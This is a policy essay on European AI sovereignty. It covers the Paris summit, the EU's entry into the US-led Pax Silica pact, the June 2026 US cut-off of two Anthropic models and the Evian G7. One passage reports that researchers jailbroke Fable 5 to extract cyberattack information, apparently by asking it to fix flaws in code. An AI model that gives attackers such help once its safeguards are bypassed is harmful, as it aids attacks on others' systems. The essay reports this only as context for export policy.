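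Vance could have answered Amodei by saying that leading companies like Amodei's might gain from strict rules, but that objection doesn't apply to Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who has no model to sell. Bengio had coordinated the first International AI Safety Report, which had more than 100 contributors and came out a week before the summit. He spent the summit discussing the risks of frontier models at side events, while the leaders talked mainly about growth.

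CSIS reported that many of the companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul had since written the frameworks they promised, but that none of them presented one in Paris, where they showed new products instead. A summit devoted to action was an obvious place to check whether companies had acted on their promises, but France did not use it that way.

Like other critics, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, saw a missed opportunity for global governance, but they welcomed the move away from Bletchley's talk of existential threats.

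The French government acknowledged the risks of AI. In a briefing published by France Diplomatie, the foreign ministry said that an ambitious international policy on trust in AI had to include anticipating "the most extreme risks". France had also opened a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January, ten days before the summit. Its tasks are to test the reliability and performance of models, make advanced models secure and support regulators. It joined an international network of about ten AI safety institutes.

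INESIA is a federation of existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, a state office that analyses digital platforms, and the national testing laboratory, LNE. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security leads it with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. It is more modest than the term "new institute" suggests, but its members are experienced. LNE, for example, had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years, in language processing, image processing and robotics (LNE, 2025). Such testing also supports autonomy, because a government that can't examine a model has to rely on what the seller, or the seller's government, says about it. But it only partly answers the critics, who wanted governments to agree on limits together, which a national institute can't do for them.

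Macron's larger defence was that the summit would change Europe's attitude to AI, and he called it "a wake-up call for our European strategy". The next day Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion, with €150 billion from private pledges and €50 billion from a Commission initiative. Europe's attitude did change, but the summit probably sped up the change more than it caused it. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) pointed to the new leadership in Washington and Brussels and to the general use of AI for national growth. Macron's defence would do little to reassure Amodei and Bengio, who were partly worried that Europe would move too fast.

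### Autonomy or convergence

Von der Leyen spoke straight after Vance, who had already left the hall and also missed Macron's closing speech. The two sides were closer on regulation than this apparent rupture suggested. In the CSIS analysis, Caroli observed that the Trump administration plainly agreed with Macron's move away from rights and risks and towards opportunity, investment and limited regulation. She also noted that Macron's description of the European model of AI included copyright, creativity and the protection of children, but omitted fundamental rights and safety, on which the EU had built its policy since 2020. The Italian journalist Bortoletto (2025), in *Von der Leyen’s “European way” to artificial intelligence*, wrote that Brussels too "appeared to align with Washington".

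At the Paris summit France asked the EU to simplify its procedures, and it held the same position afterwards. In November 2025 Macron made simplification one of his three priorities for European action on AI, a week after the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for "radical simplification" at a summit France and Germany organised in Berlin, as Science|Business reported.

Macron wanted lighter AI rules for his own reasons, not to follow Washington. France had already pushed for lighter duties on AI developers in 2023, when Joe Biden was president and Trump's return was far from certain. Macron wanted fewer European rules so that European companies could grow, preferably with European customers, while Vance wanted American companies to be able to sell freely.

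Macron and Vance also had different rules in mind. Vance's main European targets were the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, both of which weigh on American firms. Macron talked about permits, clinical trials and a single market large enough for start-ups. After Vance's speech, Macron insisted, "We need these rules for AI to move forward" (*AI development ‘needs rules’, says Macron*, Oman Observer).

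The summit showed both French autonomy and convergence with the United States. France chose its partners without asking Washington's permission and kept a declaration that the United States would not sign. It also wanted lighter rules for its own reasons, and this happened to suit the Americans. France's independence put no contract or chip delivery at risk, since the declaration was non-binding.

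The convergence may be more damaging. Nocetti told the deputies that the EU's strength in digital matters came from the size of its market, its legal instruments and its funding. Europe makes few frontier models and no leading AI chips, but it sets the terms on which others may sell to its citizens. If it relaxes those terms before European suppliers are ready, the American companies already there will be best placed to profit, and Europe will have given up some of its bargaining power. Macron's answer is to combine lighter rules with a European preference, so that the growth goes to European firms. That only works if both are adopted together, and by the end of 2025 lighter rules had wide support in Europe while the preference was still mostly a French request.

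## The case for siding with the United States, and the disputes of 2026

The case for US alignment starts with the shortage of European suppliers, which is why most European governments have been slower than France to favour them. Atlantic Council (2026) observed in February that most of these governments pointed to the lack of local alternatives when they debated digital sovereignty.

### The argument for building on American technology

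American companies lead in both AI models and chips, and American policy is to keep that lead. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration set out to make American AI the world's "gold standard" and to ensure that "our allies are building on American technology" (quoted in Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*).

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed Pax Silica and has made the most developed argument for it. His *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* responded to United Nations plans for every country to have a minimum level of its own AI. He imagined forty governments each paying for a national champion in a market too small to support it. All forty would copy last year's breakthrough while American companies worked on the next one, and the result would be "synchronized mediocrity". He wanted trusted partners to combine what they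 already do well, with one supplying computing and another minerals or capital. He said America had done this with 5G, buying network equipment from allies and focusing on the software and cloud services that run on it.

Helberg is right about duplication, and Macron made a similar point in 2024 when he asked for common European investment instead of national subsidies. His argument about duplication is weaker against a joint programme for a market of 450 million people. The 5G example supports the French position more than Helberg's. America could buy its equipment from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung, which are based in three countries, but the suppliers of frontier models that Helberg has in mind are all American.

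The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, made a more concrete case in *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would steer sensitive public-sector work away from providers tied to countries outside the EU. ICLE objected that this could deprive Europe of the best AI in cybersecurity, intelligence and defence, where second-best tools do the most harm. Supporters of European preference tend to pass over this serious drawback.

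Supporters of alignment also say that a divided West helps China, and that Europe will get better terms by helping to write a common policy than by staying out of it. The partnership Morawiecki proposed in 2023 rested on similar reasoning. Pax Silica tested the claim that taking part gives Europe more influence.

### How the EU came to sign Pax Silica

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Dutch and EU officials attended but did not sign. Science|Business reported that Helberg said members had to be "fundamentally aligned with the United States on broader geopolitical issues". At the time, Washington was threatening to take Greenland from Denmark, an EU member. Helberg also mentioned differences with the EU over software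 and AI, which Julia Hess of the Berlin think tank Interface took as pressure on Brussels to relax its rules.

The Commission nevertheless wanted to join the pact, but on 27 March 2026 it failed to get the permission it needed from member states to negotiate. France would have voted against, according to Paulic, in *Semiconductors*, because it feared that the pact would mainly serve American economic interests, under American-centred governance. Three days later French diplomats disputed that France had stood alone, saying that seven other governments had also asked for clarification and challenged Washington's refusal to negotiate, as Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026) reported. By mid-May the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), citing Bloomberg, was calling France the last holdout among the major member states. Both accounts may be accurate, if the other seven were smaller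 countries or had since dropped their objections.

The best-known French objection is that Pax Silica was an attempt to colonise Europe. Bertuzzi (2026) used the word "colonise" to summarise the French position in a Euronews article, *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, but neither quoted nor named a French official who had said it. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* then ran a headline saying that France had called the pact colonisation. Until a named speaker is found, the word is best treated as a journalist's paraphrase and should not be attributed to Macron. The French government and several others are known to have asked who would govern the initiative, how it would fit with the G7, and whether it would limit the EU's freedom over export controls and the screening of foreign investment.

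The Commission answered in a statement to the member states that the declaration was not legally binding, that export controls and investment screening would stay under existing EU law, and that it would seek the governments' guidance before Pax Silica meetings, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. France also received informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines, according to Reiners's *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (2026). Ambassadors approved the plan on 3 June without discussion. ICLE dates the signing ceremony in Washington to 23 June, and the Commission announced it on 25 June, saying that such cooperation would "contribute to the EU's tech sovereignty". Germany, the Netherlands and Greece also joined individually. France was not among the new members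 Helberg announced, according to the list in Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

Members have therefore taken on no legal duties. When reporters asked Helberg in December what signatories would have to do, he mentioned sharing information and gave few other details. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, found no new policies in the declaration and interpreted it as a signal of how the United States ranks its partners. On that reading, "allies" inside the system come first in a crisis, while "clients" outside it can buy American technology but must wait. The EU made firmer promises in its August 2025 trade deal with Washington, under which it is to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. According to IMD's *Digital sovereignty is not choosing Washington over Beijing*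 (2026), Europe also keeps those chips out of "destinations of concern", including China.

France delayed a non-binding text for a little over two months, which looks like a poor use of diplomatic effort. It did get assurances that Europe would keep deciding what it sells to China, but nobody got an assurance about what Europe can buy. The Commission had understood the 2025 deal to guarantee its access to advanced chips already, and planned to ask Washington to confirm this. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, made such guarantees his main request when he went to sign, but Reiners reports that he came home without them. So far, joining has given Europe very little influence over its access to advanced chips, which is what it most wanted.

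### The cut-off of June 2026

By the time Viola signed, the US government had already restricted foreign access to two American models, which showed why he wanted a guarantee. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, one of the most capable models in the world. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. On 12 June the government directed the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

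The Commerce Department issued the directive under its powers over exports. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export", so the order covered foreigners in California as well as people in Paris. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

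The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

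Many Europeans saw the order as a kill switch, meaning a foreign power's ability to shut off technology they depend on. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), France's AI and Digital Council called it a step towards the "practical normalisation" of such cut-offs and asked for more European computing capacity and frontier research. "Normalisation" is a strong word for the first case of its kind. The damage was also limited, since customers had had Fable 5 for only three days and few could have come to rely on it. The lasting effect was to show that an order sent on a Friday afternoon could cut all of Europe off from a leading model the same day.

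### The Evian summit and the return of the models

Three days later, Macron opened the G7 summit in Evian, where Anthropic's chief executive was among the guests. On 17 June Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised how dangerous frontier models could be, but called their response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

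Macron proposed a trusted partners scheme, which would let chosen allies, either countries or companies, use restricted American models, chiefly to strengthen their defences against cyberattack. He argued that this was in America's interest too, because nobody would buy AI that might stop working at any moment. He expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that he had discussed the options directly with Amodei.

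Access returned within weeks, but by another route. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a first group of more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the two models no longer needed export licences, and on 1 July Fable 5 came back worldwide. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). The restored Fable 5 refused more cybersecurity questions than before and passed them to a weaker model.

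These terms were between Washington and an American company and gave allies no rights. The EU signed Pax Silica while its citizens were still barred from both models. In October Reiners could describe the trusted partners scheme only as something the two sides had discussed. He added that American controls on frontier models had "only tightened" since, which is hard to reconcile with the letter of 30 June but makes more sense if he meant the growing practice of government review. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners before releasing them widely in July. A June executive order had also set up a voluntary system under which developers offer their strongest models to the American government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

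### Whether Europe can rely on American supply

Reiners, though critical of Washington, thinks the fear of a kill switch is overblown. He describes the June order as a hasty response to a security scare, made with the only legal tool available. He argues that the White House has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than telling the country's most profitable companies to stop selling. The facts support his account of the motive, since Americans also lost access to the models and the controls lasted 18 days.

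For a European hospital or electricity grid, though, motive matters less than whether the service works. A government that cuts off its allies by accident is still an unreliable supplier, and in one respect a worse one than a government that does so deliberately, because good relations don't prevent accidents. Britain was a founding member of Pax Silica and has the most established government institute for testing AI, yet the Trump administration asked American developers not to give that institute new models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), relying on a report in the Telegraph, says Washington had reversed the request by October. Both episodes ended well for the ally, but only after Washington changed its mind.

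Supporters of alignment can reply that this is a problem with one president. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* notes that Trump will have left office before many of the Commission's sovereignty measures take effect. But Joe Biden's administration also restricted AI chip exports, and Reiners lists those controls among the things that pushed Europe towards autonomy.

A written American commitment would do most to settle the matter, particularly if it guaranteed allies notice before a cut-off and kept hospitals and power companies connected during it. Without one, if Washington again starts by excluding all foreigners in the next scare, Macron's view of dependence will be hard to dispute.

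### Whether European autonomy helps China

French ministers sometimes talk as if the United States and China were alike. In March 2026 the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that both were trying to weaken Europe, according to Euronews' *Europe is ‘unknown variable’ in US-China rivalry, Barrot says* (2026). That fits poorly with Macron's insistence in 2023 that he had never placed France at an equal distance from the two. At Evian, in contrast to Barrot, Macron said democracies ultimately wanted to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes.

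France's actions are more consistent than its statements. It is increasingly tough on Chinese imports. In October 2026, French and German leaders were pushing for a European tool like America's Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against unfair trade practices. The European tool would let the EU close whole markets to Chinese goods. On exports to China, France wants Europe to make its own decisions, which is why it sought the guarantee on ASML.

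Exports matter more for limiting China's AI, because China cannot yet make machines like ASML's. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has already banned the sale of the most advanced machines to China, and nothing France obtained reverses that ban. The French position would start to help China only if Washington asked for tighter limits and Europe refused, which is possible but so far hypothetical.

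Washington's record weakens its complaint. In December 2025, the month it launched Pax Silica, it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Elcano analysis predicted that the first chips would go to military uses. The administration reasoned that refusing to sell would only hand the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. By the same reasoning, cutting off Europe should also create a competitor, but American officials have been slow to draw that conclusion.

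The better argument against France is that the pursuit of autonomy could lead European companies to Chinese models. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi are cheap, and because their weights are open, no one can cut off a company that runs them itself. A European company that fears Washington and finds Mistral too weak has good reason to choose one of them, and Reiners thinks the attraction "may prove irresistible". Autonomy would then have cost American companies revenue and spread Chinese technology through European industry. French policy invites this outcome by praising open models in general, and it has not yet delivered the remedy, which is better European open models. Figures on which open models European companies use would show how far this has gone. On chips, the evidence to look for is how France responds to the next proposal to restrict ASML.

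### Whether other Europeans follow France

Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour of joining Pax Silica, and Greece, Finland and Sweden had moved ahead on their own before the EU decided. The German position was less submissive than it looks, because Berlin, Rome and The Hague argued that Europe should join as a bloc to present a united front to Washington. France used a similar argument to reach the opposite conclusion.

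The cut-off then brought the governments closer together. Chancellor Merz said at Evian that the new technology "should be available for all countries", but added that Europe had to catch up, according to The National. By November Ifri was writing that France and Germany now shared an assessment of American disengagement and of the need to depend less on China. Germany and several other countries have since joined France in EFAI.

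*EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief* (Blancato, 2026) found that the Commission weakened the main French request, European preference in public purchasing, to avoid more tension with the United States. Germany seems willing to pay for European AI and to act against Chinese imports, but much less willing to shut out American suppliers. It has reason to be cautious, since a trade fight with Washington would hurt its exporters badly. Governments and the European Parliament can still amend the proposals. Germany's vote on the purchasing rule will be better evidence of French influence than any joint declaration.

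### Asking for access while building alternatives

Macron spent his own summit requesting American models, and critics could fairly ask how that fits with his warnings against becoming a vassal. The request need not be a contradiction, because he has not asked for self-sufficiency. A bank defending itself against hackers should not have to wait years for a European equivalent of Mythos.

The trusted partners scheme still fits poorly with Macron's policy. Washington would draw up the list of partners and could remove a name from it, so members would depend on American permission, which autonomy is supposed to make unnecessary. The scheme would be acceptable as a stopgap but a mistake as a long-term plan, especially if privileged access made governments less willing to pay for alternatives.

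Macron's best argument at Evian was his warning to the Americans that customers would leave a supplier who might cut them off. That threat works only if the customers have an alternative, and for the most demanding work in 2026 they mostly had none. Reiners reports that the EU and Canada are now looking to band together to strengthen their bargaining position and explore other options. A credible substitute would make access to American AI easier to obtain, and Europe would lose less if Washington withdrew it.
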